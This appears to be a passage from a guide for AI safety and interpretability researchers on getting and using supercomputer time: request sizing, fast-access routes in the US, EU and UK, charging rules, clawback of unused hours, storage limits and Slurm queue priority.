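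These arguments weaken as the request gets smaller. The average project on Frontier received 827,000 node-hours for 2026, or about 3.3 million GPU-hours. If that is worth several million dollars, a GPU-hour is worth very roughly a dollar or two, and an interpretability project that needs 70 GPU-hours uses about $100 of computing time. Having a panel of senior scientists review that request would cost more than it could save. The time an applicant spends writing a 15-page application is also worth more than $100, so requiring one would be wasteful even if the process were perfectly fair.

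Reviewers also have less evidence to assess when the work is exploratory. They can judge the question, the team and the first experiment, but even experts can't check the size of the eleventh experiment if its design depends on the tenth. Precise milestones for such work mainly reflect how well applicants write milestones.

A group can often estimate how many runs it will need before it knows which ones. Michael and Middelkoop (2025), in *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, give an example they rate as excellent. The applicants expected about 200 training runs across four tasks. For the first task, they planned 40 runs to test different models and datasets, and did not have to specify each configuration. They calculated the whole request from their previous paper, which had shown that one run took roughly 500 GPU-hours on an A100.

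A weaker example asks for 18,000 node-hours on a machine with four GPUs per node, which is 72,000 GPU-hours. As evidence, it mentions earlier experiments that used about 1,000 and 2,000 GPU-hours, without explaining how many of these the new project would need. Michael and Middelkoop's advice is "show your math!" (Even an example they call excellent slips here. It prices 50 million input tokens at $5 per million and 75 million output tokens at $15 per million, and gets $1,335 a month instead of $1,375.)

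For alignment experiments, the calculation could be as simple as this:

G = m × Σ nᵢ gᵢ tᵢ

G is the number of GPU-hours to request. For each experiment type i, n is the expected number of runs, g the number of GPUs per run and t the hours per run. The multiplier m covers failed runs and preliminary experiments. For two projects from the previous section, m is 1.7 to 2.8 for *Steerable but Not Decodable* and 2.4 for *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*.

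Suppose a group plans 30 fine-tuning runs of three hours each and 200 patching runs of half an hour each, all on one GPU. The planned runs take 190 GPU-hours, so with m at 2.5 the group requests 475. A reviewer can question each of these numbers without knowing what the 150th patching run will be. Two papers are weak evidence for a multiplier, though, so a group with logs from its own earlier work should use them to estimate m.

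Review can also be much faster, even at a centre that runs some of the largest machines. In January 2026, Argonne invited proposals for APEX, a programme for new uses of AI in science. *ALCF Issues AI for Science Program Call for Proposals, Feb. 27 Deadline* (insideHPC, 2026) lists 27 February as the deadline for proposals, 27 March as the date for decisions and 1 May as the start date. Four weeks were apparently enough to review proposals for two-year projects. APEX is much smaller than INCITE, so this does not prove that INCITE could review proposals as quickly.

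### The shorter routes compared

Most programmes now have at least one route with less paperwork. The times in this table are the programmes' own targets or descriptions, not independent measurements. Some run until a decision is made, and others until the applicant gets access to the machine.

| Route | Time | Maximum size | Review | Who may apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INCITE | About 5 months to a decision, 7.5 to the start | 2 million node-hours, more in special cases | Scientific panels and technical assessment | Researchers in any country |
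| ALCC | 4 months to a decision, 5 to the start | Separate limit for each machine | Outside experts and department managers | Universities, industry, government agencies |
| ACCESS Explore | Often within a day | 400,000 credits | Short summary and CV | Researchers, including graduate students |
| NAIRR Start-Up | Within 2 weeks | Capped, one machine or service | Online form, optional extra page | US-based organisations |
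| NAIRR full request | Within 3 months, then 1 to 3 weeks of set-up | Depends on what is available | At least two reviewers, then matching to a machine | US-based organisations |
| EuroHPC Development | 2 weeks after a monthly deadline | 4,500 node-hours | Technical check | Academia, industry, public bodies |
| EuroHPC Regular | 4 months after the deadline | 1.8 million node-hours | Scientific and technical review | Academia, industry, public bodies |
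| EuroHPC Extreme Scale | 6 months after the deadline | 3 million node-hours | Scientific and technical review | Academia, industry, public bodies |
| EuroHPC AI for Science | 1 month after the deadline | 90,000 node-hours | AI and technical experts | Academia, industry, public bodies; possibly only with EU funding |
| EuroHPC Playground | 2 working days | 5,000 GPU-hours | Eligibility and technical check, first come, first served | Firms, especially new users |
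| EuroHPC Fast Lane | 4 working days | 50,000 GPU-hours | Technical check, first come, first served | Small firms and start-ups that know HPC |
| EuroHPC Large Scale | 2 weeks after a twice-monthly deadline | 2.4 million GPU-hours | Innovation and impact | Firms |
| AIRR Gateway | About 1 month to access | 10,000 GPU-hours | One light review, then a partial lottery | UK researchers in academia, industry and other organisations |
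| AIRR Rapid Access | At most 2 weeks to access | 20,000 GPU-hours | One light review | Small and medium UK firms |
| AIRR AI Open Access | Fixed deadlines | 1.4 million GPU-hours | Fit with AI-for-science priorities | UK researchers and AI developers |

The sizes are not directly comparable, because a node-hour equals several GPU-hours on most of these machines and ACCESS credits convert to different amounts of time on different machines.

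### NAIRR and ACCESS in the United States

A full request to NAIRR includes a project description of up to three pages. Michael and Middelkoop describe a monthly cycle in which two or more people review each proposal. A committee with a member from every organisation that provides computing time then matches the successful projects to machines and may change the amount of time awarded. Applicants hear back within three months and need another one to three weeks to get set up.

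Argonne's computing facility, ALCF, gives a much shorter time in *NAIRR Program*, promising that reviewers will decide by the end of the month on any request that arrives by the 15th. The matching step could explain the difference, but a group planning its work should allow three months.

The Start-Up route replaces the three pages with an online form and an optional page, and takes two weeks at most. The group gets a capped amount of time on one machine for up to three months. Michael and Middelkoop recommend using it to set up software and measure how long runs take, which provides the evidence a full request needs. A researcher who wants to test one idea about a model's internals may not need a full request.

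ACCESS is even faster. Its smallest tier, Explore, requires a title, keywords, one or two paragraphs about the project and a CV. The University of Michigan's *Getting Started with the NSF ACCESS Program* estimates that the form takes 10 to 20 minutes and adds that many users get an answer within a day. NJEdge (2026), a New Jersey education technology consortium, reports that ACCESS approves most requests in under 24 hours.

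Approval gives a project credits, which it exchanges for time on a specific machine. The organisation that runs the machine has a say in that exchange, so the full wait may be longer than 24 hours. Even so, ACCESS has matched its review to the size of the request unusually well. For Maximize, its largest tier, it still asks for ten pages and sends them to a panel. Graduate students can lead Explore projects for their dissertations (Johnson, *Expanding ACCESS to Students*), so they do not have to wait for a supervisor to apply.

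The Department of Energy's centres offer less to small applicants outside the yearly competitions. NERSC, for example, has a class of "Exploratory" projects and takes proposals all year, but it distributes most of its time before the year begins, so mid-year applicants can apply only for what is left.

### What the NAIRR operations centre changes

When NSF announced the operations centre, Government Executive (2026) reported that NAIRR had been due to expire in January 2026 and was becoming a permanent part of the agency's research infrastructure. NSF's announcement, which names the Texas Advanced Computing Center as San Diego's partner, describes NAIRR as "long-term" and "sustained" but does not use the word "permanent".

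*Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem with the Launch of the NSF NAIRR Operations Center* (Bruch, 2026) gives the centre's award as $35 million over five years, or $7 million a year. The centre's listed tasks, which do not include buying GPUs, are to run a single national portal, coordinate resource providers, and offer training and support.

A single portal could make it easier to apply to NAIRR, but the number of projects it can support still depends on how much time agencies, universities and companies contribute. Three contributors, Nvidia's DGX Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud, were already "on pause" in Michael and Middelkoop's September 2025 list. The new centre will take over "appropriate functions" from the pilot. Neither announcement mentions Start-Up awards or how long reviews will take, so it is too early to count on the two-week route continuing.

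### EuroHPC's fast routes are for firms

EuroHPC's AI Factories have the shortest waits in Europe. EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories* (2025) offers small awards within two working days. Staff handle applications in the order they arrive and check eligibility and technical feasibility, without ranking them on merit. EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories* offers up to 50,000 GPU-hours within four working days to small firms and start-ups that already know how to use supercomputers. For larger requests, the Large Scale route takes two weeks from either of its two monthly deadlines and adds an assessment of innovation and impact.

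First come, first served is a reasonable way to hand out small awards while there is spare computing time. If demand exceeds supply, a weak project could take hours that a better one needs a week later. EuroHPC limits that risk by keeping Playground awards small.

According to EuroHPC JU's *FAQs*, the call that contains Playground, Fast Lane and Large Scale accepts applicants from industry only. EuroHPC JU says it designed these routes to give start-ups and other small firms priority. A university researcher could easily think they are eligible for Playground, because EuroHPC describes it as being for small and medium-sized enterprises, start-ups "and entry level users".

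Academics can use the AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects route, which has six deadlines in 2026 and takes about a month after each. But IT4Innovations lists the route's smallest award as 20,000 node-hours, or 80,000 GPU-hours on a machine with four GPUs per node. The four full training runs in *Alignment Pretraining* used about that much in total. The route may also require EU funding. IT4Innovations describes it as being for work "funded through EU programmes", while EuroHPC JU lists academia, research institutes, public authorities and industry as eligible without mentioning a grant. A group without EU funding should ask whether it is eligible before writing a proposal.

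Development Access may suit academic safety researchers better, even though EuroHPC classes it with traditional supercomputing. Applications are due monthly, face only a technical check and take two weeks from the deadline. Awards range from 800 to 4,500 node-hours, or up to 18,000 GPU-hours at four GPUs per node. The stated purpose is to develop and optimise code and algorithms, which fits a new way of training sparse autoencoders fairly well. A study of whether an existing model hides its intentions fits less well, and approval probably depends on how strictly the host centre reads the rules.

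### AIRR's light review and partial lottery

In Britain, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the government's research funder, handles applications to AIRR. Since an update in October 2026, its small awards cover Isambard-AI and Zenith, which has replaced Dawn in Cambridge. UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* describes the Gateway route, which offers 10,000 GPU-hours to researchers in academia, industry and other organisations.

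One member of the delivery team scores each Gateway application on its new use of AI, its expected benefits and its support for government policy. Applications then go into one of three tiers. Every fortnight, the team allocates the available time, starting with the top tier and drawing lots when there is not enough for everyone. Applicants who have never used AIRR have priority. If any time remains, the middle tier may also enter a draw. UKRI aims to give successful applicants access to the machine about a month after they submit.

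A lottery is a reasonable way to choose among small exploratory projects. One person reading a short form can pick out the weak applications, but cannot reliably predict which of two good ones will produce the better finding. Drawing lots between the good applications takes little effort and gives newcomers the same chance as famous laboratories.

However, it makes follow-up work harder to plan. A group whose application is unsuccessful has to resubmit it to enter the next draw. A group that finds something interesting with its first award also goes into the second draw behind all the newcomers in the top tier. UKRI lets researchers apply as often as they like but requires every application to stand alone, which is awkward when a second project follows from the results of the first.

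Rapid Access, which is for small and medium-sized firms developing AI products before launch, does not use the lottery. UKRI reviews applications every week and aims to give successful firms access within two weeks. Reviewers check only whether the project is in scope, whether AIRR would add value and whether there are compliance problems. Firms can get twice as many GPU-hours as a university group gets through Gateway.

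For larger awards, Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* lists only one other current AIRR route, AI Open Access, which starts at 50,000 GPU-hours and has fixed deadlines. UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity* ties this route to priorities such as materials science, nuclear fusion, medical research and quantum technologies. The last priority listed, "AI-driven research and scientific discovery", is broad, but it describes using AI to study something else. A team that wants to train several models to see which becomes deceptive would have to interpret it loosely.

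UKRI has also offered an Innovator route and expected applicants to have already used a smaller award. If they had not, UKRI treated the first month as a trial and held back part of the award until the team had shown that its work was "feasible and scalable", for example by using at least 10,000 GPU-hours. This trial is sensible for a group preparing a large training run but strange for interpretability researchers, who might show that a method works using 70 GPU-hours.

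### Where safety researchers fit

Most of the alignment and interpretability projects in the previous section would fit within the smallest fast awards. Even *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, with all its evaluation sweeps, would fit within a Playground award of 5,000 GPU-hours. Eligibility is a bigger problem than award size, and the rules vary considerably from place to place.

An American university group is probably best placed to get computing time. It can apply to ACCESS in an afternoon and get an answer from NAIRR Start-Up within two weeks. Since interpretability is one of NAIRR's stated goals, the group can describe its interpretability research as such.

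A British university group can expect to wait about a month for Gateway access if its application succeeds. UKRI's examples of suitable research include algorithms that resist adversarial attacks and "provide clear explanations for their decisions", which covers much of interpretability. Its reviewers also want to know how a project serves industrial strategy or other policy, which is easier to show for a medical model than for a study of attention heads.

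A university group in the EU has the worst options, because it is not allowed to use Playground or Fast Lane, which would suit its experiments well. A three-person start-up selling a tool to detect deceptive models could be on a EuroHPC machine by the end of the week, while the academics who invented the method must wait for a monthly deadline and then another two weeks. Helping start-ups is a legitimate aim for public money, and large firms can pay for their own GPUs, but a small academic project needs a quick answer for the same reasons as a small commercial one. Letting academics use Playground would use at most 5,000 GPU-hours per project.

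Researchers without an institution have trouble getting supercomputer time almost everywhere. NAIRR requires everyone on a project to work through an eligible organisation based in the United States, and does not accept personal email addresses. Gateway requires the project's leader to have a contract with an organisation until after the project ends. These rules help the programmes know who is using their machines, but they exclude people who do alignment research on personal grants unless a university or non-profit will host them.

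The content of the research can also rule out a route. NAIRR requires projects to share their results openly, which is a problem for a team that has found a reliable way to break a model's safeguards and wants to tell only the developer. INCITE's centres cannot hold information about the development of nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, according to Berrill and colleagues. A group that wants to test whether a model gives dangerous help with a pathogen will need another machine, even if its code scales well.

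## What an award contains: fixed hours and fixed dates

When small experiments depend on each other, an award usually expires before the researcher has used all its hours. EuroHPC's Playground route offers up to 5,000 GPU-hours for up to three months, according to IT4Innovations' *Get access to services and infrastructure of the AI Factory*. Three months contain about 65 working days, so a researcher who finishes one three-hour run on one GPU each working day will use about 195 GPU-hours, or 4% of the maximum.

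### How centres charge for a job

The cost of a job follows a simple formula in NERSC's *QOSes and Charges*:

charge = hours run × nodes × priority factor × machine factor

The machine factor is 1 on Perlmutter, NERSC's current machine. The priority factor is 1 for an ordinary job and 2 for an urgent one, rising to 4 once a project has used 20% of its allocation on urgent jobs. NERSC charges jobs it may interrupt a quarter of the normal GPU rate after their first two hours. It charges ordinary GPU jobs on 128 or more nodes half the normal rate, so a large training run uses less of the allocation per GPU-hour than a small experiment.

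How much of an allocation a one-GPU experiment uses depends on whether the centre can charge for part of a node. Ordinary jobs on NERSC's Perlmutter take whole nodes of four GPUs each, but a job in the shared class can take one or two GPUs and be charged for a quarter or half of the node. Isambard-AI, run by the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing (BriCS), charges 0.25 node-hours for one hour on one GPU (BriCS, *How Isambard works*). The US National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) charges most jobs on its Derecho machine for every GPU in a node, however few they request. With four GPUs per node, a patching project that needs 60 GPU-hours would be charged for 240 if it ran one single-GPU experiment at a time. The group could avoid the extra charge by running four experiments at once, but not if each one depends on the result of the previous one.

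Some centres divide nodes further. NHR@ZIB, a supercomputing centre in Berlin, charges 600 units an hour for a node with four A100 GPUs, 150 for a single GPU and about 21 for a slice of a GPU. A slice has 10 or 20 GB of memory, which is enough to train a probe or run a small language model.

A job's memory request can also increase the hours charged to an award. NCSA's *Job Accounting* explains the charges on Delta, a machine at the University of Illinois, where each A100 in a four-GPU node comes with 62.5 GB of the node's main memory. A job that requests one GPU and 125 GB would therefore be charged for two GPUs. Interpretability researchers could easily incur this extra charge by accident, since they often hold saved activations in main memory.

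Because GPU-hours count reserved time, researchers use them even while they think. This is manageable if the centre counts single GPUs. Someone who reserves one GPU for eight hours every working day uses 520 GPU-hours in three months, about a tenth of a Playground award. If the centre counted whole four-GPU nodes, the same habit would use over 40% of the award.

### Storage

Disk space is also limited. OLCF, the computing facility at Oak Ridge, gives each project 50 GB of backed-up space for long-term files and 50 TB of fast temporary space for running jobs. OLCF does not back up the temporary space and may delete any file there that nobody has opened for 90 days.

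Activations can fill this space quickly. If a model computes 4,096 numbers per token at each layer and each number is stored in two bytes, one layer's activations take about 8 KB per token. That comes to 0.4 TB for 50 million tokens and 12 TB for 1.5 billion, the number used in Chanin's longest training runs for sparse autoencoders. At 12 TB per layer, OLCF's temporary space would hold only four layers. Groups can avoid storing activations by computing them during training and then discarding them, but they must repeat the computation each time they train.

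A 90-day limit is generous for a group that analyses its simulation output straight away, but more of a problem for one that saves activations, works on another idea for four months and then wants to test a new probe on the old data. OLCF considers exemption requests every week, but the group has to remember to submit one.

### An award as a number of GPUs

To see how much computing an award contains, divide its GPU-hours by the hours in the award period:

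c = G / (24 × D)

G is the number of GPU-hours, D the number of days, and c the number of GPUs the award could run continuously. The last column of the table shows how many GPUs the group would need if it ran them for only 40 hours a week.

| Award | GPU-hours | Period | GPUs without pause | GPUs at 40 hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroHPC Playground, largest | 5,000 | 3 months | 2.3 | 10 |
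| EuroHPC Fast Lane, smallest | 10,000 | 3 months | 4.6 | 19 |
| EuroHPC Fast Lane, largest | 50,000 | 3 months | 23 | 96 |
| AIRR Innovator, largest | 150,000 | 6 months | 34 | 144 |
| AIRR AI Open Access, smallest | 50,000 | 12 months | 5.7 | 24 |
| AIRR AI Open Access, largest | 1.4 million | 12 months | 160 | 671 |

A Playground award is about the right size for one or two people who leave jobs running overnight. The largest AI Open Access award would cover 70 training runs the size of those in *Alignment Pretraining*. A group that works interactively during the day could hardly use up the largest Fast Lane award or anything larger.

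An award's period matters as much as its number of hours. UKRI's *Access to High Performance Computing* (2025) includes a GPU service that limits projects to three months. Earlier applicants to that service received between 5,000 and 100,000 GPU-hours per quarter. Using 100,000 GPU-hours in three months requires about 46 GPUs running continuously, while using them over a year requires about 11.

EuroHPC's AI for Science route grants access for six months, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025) and IT4Innovations' *How to access European supercomputers in 2026*. The 12-month figure given elsewhere probably comes from an earlier EuroHPC call for AI and data-intensive work, which ENCCS's *Supercomputing access for AI* (2024) describes as granting one year. Under the 2025 call, scientific users can apply with or without EU funding,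 but industrial users need an EU-funded project.

The size of these awards is also unclear. IT4Innovations' AI Factory page gives a range of 20,000 to 90,000 GPU-hours, but EuroHPC JU lists the route's resources in node-hours. If the figures are node-hours, with four GPUs per node, the range is equivalent to 18 to 82 GPUs running continuously for six months. Applicants should check the unit before calculating a request.

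### A slow start and a large sweep

Alignment projects often use little computing time while researchers work out what to test, and much more once they know. A group might win the smallest AI Open Access award, 50,000 GPU-hours for a year. For eight months it patches activations, trains probes and tries small fine-tuning runs, using 500 GPU-hours a month. It then finds a comparison worth running on several models with many seeds, and has 46,000 GPU-hours left for the last four months. Using them all would take 16 GPUs running day and night, which is possible on a machine with thousands of GPUs.

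BriCS's *Resource Management Model* expects groups to use their allocations evenly, and says that using a year's allocation in one month would be unfair to other users. UKRI's *AI open access call* goes further and imposes usage quotas over the life of each project, to make access "predictable and fair". The call does not give the quotas' size or say whether a group can carry unused quota forward. If UKRI allowed a twelfth of the award each month and did not let groups carry unused hours forward, the group in the example could use only about 16,700 GPU-hours in its last four months and would lose the other 29,300.

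The fairness argument is strong for the largest awards. Isambard-AI has 5,448 GPUs, and a project that spent 1.4 million GPU-hours in one month would use 35% of their capacity for that month. Spending 50,000 GPU-hours would use just over 1%, which other users would barely notice.

UKRI budgeted up to 8 million GPU-hours for this call, for projects starting from 24 August 2026, and does not accept requests to delay a start significantly. Projects of the same length will therefore finish at about the same time. If these small projects all left their hours to the same final month, they would need about 11,000 GPUs, twice as many as the machine has. Quotas are one way to prevent this. Staggering the start dates would also help, and would do less harm to groups that need time to think.

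### Why centres take unspent hours back

A centre cannot store computing time. If a GPU sits idle for an hour in March, nobody can use that hour in December, so a group that postpones its work competes with everyone else for fewer remaining hours.

NERSC's projects use their time unevenly. On 1 April 2024, only 27% of projects were on pace to use at least 90% of their GPU award by the end of the year, while 7% had already done so (NERSC's *Allocation Reductions*). By 1 October, the figures were 40% and 24%. Nearly a quarter of projects had almost run out with more than three months to go, while most of the others were on pace to leave hours unused. NERSC moves time from slow projects to those that need it, and expects this to shorten the queues late in the year.

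INCITE has even more need to take hours back from slow projects, because it hands out all its time when it announces the awards and keeps nothing in reserve (INCITE (2024)). OLCF's policy guide and ALCF's *Pullback Policy* show that INCITE's two host centres do this on the same dates and at the same thresholds. The next table compares INCITE's rules with those of ALCC, whose allocation year runs from July to June.

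| Programme | Date of check | Share of award used | Cut to the unused hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| INCITE | 1 May | Under 10% | Up to 30% |
| INCITE | 1 May | 10% to 15% | Up to 15% |
| INCITE | 1 September | Under 10% | Up to 75% |
| INCITE | 1 September | 10% to 33% | Up to 50% |
| INCITE | 1 September | 33% to 50% | Up to 33% |
| ALCC | 1 November 2026 | Under 10% | 25% |
| ALCC | 1 November 2026 | 10% to 25% | 15% |
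| ALCC | 1 March 2027 | Under 25% | 50% |
| ALCC | 1 March 2027 | 25% to 50% | 25% |

These cuts add up. An ALCC project with 100,000 node-hours might use 5,000 in its first four months and another 5,000 in the next four, saving 90,000 for a final sweep. On 1 November it would lose 23,750 of its 95,000 unused hours. On 1 March it would lose half of its remaining 66,250, leaving 33,125 for the sweep. ALCF still lists an older ALCC rule, under which a project had to use half its hours in seven months and lost only the unused time above 50%. That rule would have left the same project with 50,000.

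Project leaders can contest these cuts. The DOE Office of Science sends ALCC projects a reminder two weeks before each cut and considers written requests for exemption until one week before. INCITE's centres decide case by case after talking to the project's leader, and their percentages are maximums. A group with a good reason for waiting may keep its hours, but it has to justify the delay twice a year.

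INCITE's first usage deadline could become stricter by accident. Its 2027 awards begin on 1 February, but these rules assume a 1 January start. Unless the centres move the first check, new projects will have three months instead of four to use 15% of their hours.

### Checking a project against its own plan

NERSC has a gentler method. Applicants estimate how much of their time they will use in each quarter, and NERSC compares their actual use with that estimate. In 2024 it took back half the shortfall:

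cut = 0.5 × (planned use − actual use)

In an example that NERSC sent to its users, a project with 10,000 node-hours plans to use 2,500 in the first quarter but uses only 1,000, so it loses 750, half of the 1,500 it left unused. NERSC changes the details every year but still bases the cuts on each project's estimates. The National Laboratory of the Rockies, another Department of Energy laboratory, describes a similar system in *Resource Allocation Reductions*. It adopted the system in 2021 because more users wanted different amounts in different quarters.

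A group that expects a slow start can therefore put 5% of its hours in each of the first three quarters and 85% in the last, and it loses no hours as long as it keeps to that plan. The group still has to guess when it will understand its problem well enough to run the sweep, but guessing too late carries no penalty until the year ends.

If everyone planned to use their hours in the last quarter, the machine would be overwhelmed. NERSC adds up the estimates and, if too many fall in the same quarter, works with users and programme managers to spread them out. This compromise is sensible because it gives the centre advance warning of a rush and treats uneven use as a scheduling problem rather than as evidence of a failing project.

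NERSC also exempts some projects from cuts, including those in its Exploratory and Educational classes, and makes no cuts in a project's first 60 days. An interpretability group with an Exploratory award can spend as much of the year as it likes on its first few experiments.

### Do hours used show progress?

AIRR's Innovator route gave new teams a trial month and used their consumption to decide whether to release the full award. UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Dawn AIRR supercomputers* offered 50,000 to 150,000 GPU-hours over six months. A team would have needed to run 14 GPUs continuously to reach UKRI's example figure of 10,000 GPU-hours within the trial month.

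The route closed to applications in January 2026, and AI Open Access now serves some of the same needs. UKRI no longer mentions a figure, but it scores AI Open Access applicants on their previous use of GPUs and on whether their research needs more of them.

Consumption is a practical test because centres already measure it, it is the same for every field, and nobody has to read a report. Low consumption is also a good warning sign for big projects. A team that has used 5% of its 500,000 node-hours by May probably has a program that doesn't work or a post it hasn't filled. At the maximum rate, INCITE could take back 142,500 node-hours (570,000 GPU-hours) from such a team, enough for 114 awards of Playground's size.

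For small experiments, the number of hours used is a poor test of whether a group is using its award well. A group can use 10,000 GPU-hours on a sweep over the wrong settings, or pass UKRI's example test by holding 14 idle GPUs for a month. Rules against underuse also encourage groups to launch a sweep before they know which one is worth running, which keeps the machine busy but is more wasteful than leaving the hours unused.

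Basing awards on past consumption can also penalise efficiency, as a case from physics suggests. In *NERSC AY 2026 DOE Mission Science Allocation Award*, Austregesilo (2025) told colleagues on a particle-physics experiment that they had used only 86,000 of their 200,000 node-hours at NERSC. They had tuned their software early in the year and still processed two full datasets and part of a third. They received 50,000 node-hours for 2026, less than they had requested, and Austregesilo assumed that the low use was part of the reason.

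The award was not clearly unfair, though. Austregesilo thought 50,000 would be nearly enough for the next dataset, and the group could apply for more if it ran out by summer. NERSC's programme managers may have matched the award to the group's lower computing needs. The risk is that other groups will expect to lose hours the following year if they make their code faster, and so have little reason to do it.

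Centres have other evidence of progress. OLCF requires a report from every project each quarter, and it stops a project's jobs if the report is a month late. A small alignment group could use a paragraph of that report to explain what it has learned and what the remaining hours are for. Staff would need to read that paragraph only for projects that fall below the threshold. Centres could skip the check for the smallest awards, because a quarter of a 5,000 GPU-hour award is only about 14 minutes of Isambard-AI's capacity.

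### Running out early

Some groups have the opposite problem and use up their hours before the award ends. When a project's balance reaches zero, BriCS lets running jobs finish but starts no new ones. It also won't start a job unless the balance covers the full walltime requested. A project with 10 node-hours left can't start a one-node run that usually takes six hours if the user has requested 12 to be safe.

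American centres are more lenient with projects that use up their hours. INCITE projects can keep submitting jobs at a lower priority, and their leaders can ask whether another programme has spare time. NERSC projects that run out can use a free job class called overrun. According to NERSC, overrun jobs have the lowest priority on the machine and may have to stop after two hours if a more urgent job arrives. That is good enough for a patching experiment or a short fine-tuning run with no fixed deadline.

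To get more time on Isambard-AI, a group has to ask whoever made the award, usually UKRI. BriCS cannot extend a project or support a request for an extension. The rules are much more flexible for the University of Bristol, which hosts the machine and has its own share. BriCS gives a Bristol project 1,000 node-hours (4,000 GPU-hours) by default. The project's leader can request up to five top-ups a year of 500 node-hours each, or up to 1,000 node-hours at a time from spare capacity, which must be used within 31 days.

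This arrangement suits exploratory research very well. A group can start small, ask for more when it has a result worth following up, and get a burst of computing for a sweep without saving up hours for it. The 31-day grants also address the centre's worry about idle time, because they use spare hours and expire before anyone can hoard them. Bristol can be generous to a few hundred of its own researchers, but a national programme might run out of spare hours in a morning. UKRI could still try the arrangement with a small part of the machine.

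### Between two awards

Hours left at the end of an award expire, and access to files may end on the same day. On Isambard-AI, members lose access to their project storage after the project's end date, and BriCS deletes what remains there (BriCS's *Project policies*). OLCF gives members 30 days after a project ends to log in and fetch their data, but they cannot run jobs. It deletes any remaining data 90 days after the project ends.

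Whether a second award avoids this depends on how the programme grants it. BriCS's *Follow on project* describes two methods, and the programme chooses between them, not the centre or the group. It can add hours to the existing project, which leaves all files and users in place. It can also create a new project, but the leader then has to invite everybody again and move the data before the old storage closes.

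A group must also apply early to avoid a gap between awards. Under the dates in EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for Regular Access Mode*, a Regular Access award might run from 15 February 2026 to 14 February 2027. Decisions take four months, so the last deadline that avoids a gap is 4 September 2026, less than seven months after the first award began. A group that spent those months on exploration must justify its next award before it has run its main experiment. The AI for Science route is easier despite its shorter awards, because a group can apply about a month before its hours expire.

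INCITE awards can last up to three years but come up for renewal every year. When INCITE has declined to renew a project, it has often been because the project's scope changed or it made too little progress towards its original goals. Changing direction after an unexpected result is normal in interpretability, so a group should describe its goal as a question about models, such as "How do these models represent deception?", rather than as a method, such as "train sparse autoencoders on every layer". The group could then keep the same goal if sparse autoencoders failed.

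People also leave between awards, and the project can lose their files. OLCF keeps a departing user's home directory for 90 days after closing the account, and its staff do not normally give anyone else access to a member's private files, even the project's leader. The leader can ask OLCF to reassign files in the project's own storage areas. If a graduating student kept the only working copy of an analysis script in a home directory, the project may therefore lose months of work. At NERSC, the leader of a continuing project must reactivate its members before they can use the new year's hours.

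A small group can protect itself against a gap fairly easily by keeping its code, prompts, random seeds and trained probes, which take up very little space, and using them to compute the activations again on another machine. Keeping the activations themselves is harder, because moving 12 TB over a connection that sustains one gigabit per second takes more than a day, and few universities will store them for long. Computing the activations took only a few hours per model in *Model vs. User*, so a group that expects a gap could set aside enough compute time to do it twice.

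## How the batch queue decides when an experiment starts

A group with thousands of unused hours still has to queue for every job. On most supercomputers, a program called Slurm decides when each job starts. Reuther and colleagues describe it as the de facto standard scheduler in high-performance computing. Each centre chooses its own settings, so the same job can start within minutes on one machine and the next day on another with identical GPUs.

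### What a job declares

Slurm schedules each job using the details in its job script: the nodes or GPUs, the memory, the walltime, the project to charge and the partition, which is a set of nodes with its own rules. Some centres use these details to sort jobs into separate queues. NSCC Singapore, the national supercomputing centre, uses a different scheduler and lists its queues in *Queue Structure*. Its main service has separate queues for jobs on one GPU, on two or three, on four, and on more than four. It also has one queue for jobs of up to two hours and another for jobs of more than a day. A 90-minute job therefore can't use the two-hour queue if its user requests three hours to be safe.

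On Delta, the University of Illinois machine, a job with no stated walltime gets 30 minutes, according to ACCESS's *Delta GPU*, so an hour-long fine-tuning run would stop halfway.

Slurm copies the job script when the user submits it, but the job reads its Python files only when it starts. A researcher who spots a bug in one of those files can fix it while the job waits, without losing the job's place in the queue. However, editing the same files for the next experiment may also change the one still waiting.

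### Priority

Slurm gives every waiting job a priority number. SchedMD's *Multifactor Priority Plugin*, from the company that develops Slurm, gives the formula. Without a few less common terms, it is

P = w₁A + w₂F + w₃J + w₄R + w₅Q

A is the job's age, F is its group's fair-share factor, J is the job's size, R is the priority of its partition, and Q is the priority of its service class, such as ordinary or urgent. Each factor lies between 0 and 1, and the centre sets the weights w.

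The age factor grows while a job waits and by default reaches 1 after a week. The size factor favours large jobs unless the centre reverses it, and a job that requests the whole machine gets 1. Large jobs get this preference because they need many nodes to be free at once.

SchedMD's sample settings give fair-share a weight of 10,000, give age, size and partition a weight of 1,000 each, and give service class a weight of zero. The age factor reaches its maximum after two weeks, so each day of waiting until then adds about 71 points to a job's priority. On a machine with 1,000 nodes, a one-node job gets one point for its size and a 500-node job gets 500.

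By default, a job's age factor does not grow while Slurm holds it until another job finishes, as it might with the 144 repair runs described earlier. SchedMD notes that centres can change this. Submitting a chain of ten jobs in advance saves the researcher from getting up at night to submit the next one, but each later job starts to gain age priority only when the job before it finishes.

Slurm first considers jobs that can interrupt others, jobs with nodes booked in advance and jobs in favoured partitions. It uses the priority number only to order jobs that are equal on all three counts.

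### Fair-share

Fair-share lowers the priority of groups that have recently used more than their share of the machine. It is separate from the allocation and never bars a group from running jobs, so even a group far over its share can use nodes that would otherwise be idle.

The classic version, in simplified form, is easy to calculate. In SchedMD's *Classic Fairshare Algorithm*, the factor is

F = 2^(−U/S)

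U is the group's share of recent use and S is the share it is entitled to. A group that has used exactly its share gets 0.5. By default, the weight of past use halves every seven days.

Suppose an interpretability group is entitled to 2% of a machine and has recently used 1%. Its factor is 2^(−0.5), or 0.71, which is worth about 7,100 points under the sample settings. A large sweep then raises the group's recent use to 6%, and the factor falls to 2^(−3), or 0.125, which is worth 1,250 points. A patching job submitted after the sweep would start with about 5,800 fewer points than one submitted before it, and waiting could add at most 1,000.

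The sample settings halve the weight of past use every two weeks. If the group ran nothing else and the machine stayed equally busy, its factor would recover to 0.35 after two weeks and 0.59 after four, and would return to 0.71 after just over five.

This is awkward for iterative research. Researchers often run a sweep to find out what to test next, and the next test then joins the queue when the group's priority is at its lowest. But it is hard to call the rule unfair when a group has just used three times its share and other groups are waiting to run their own experiments.

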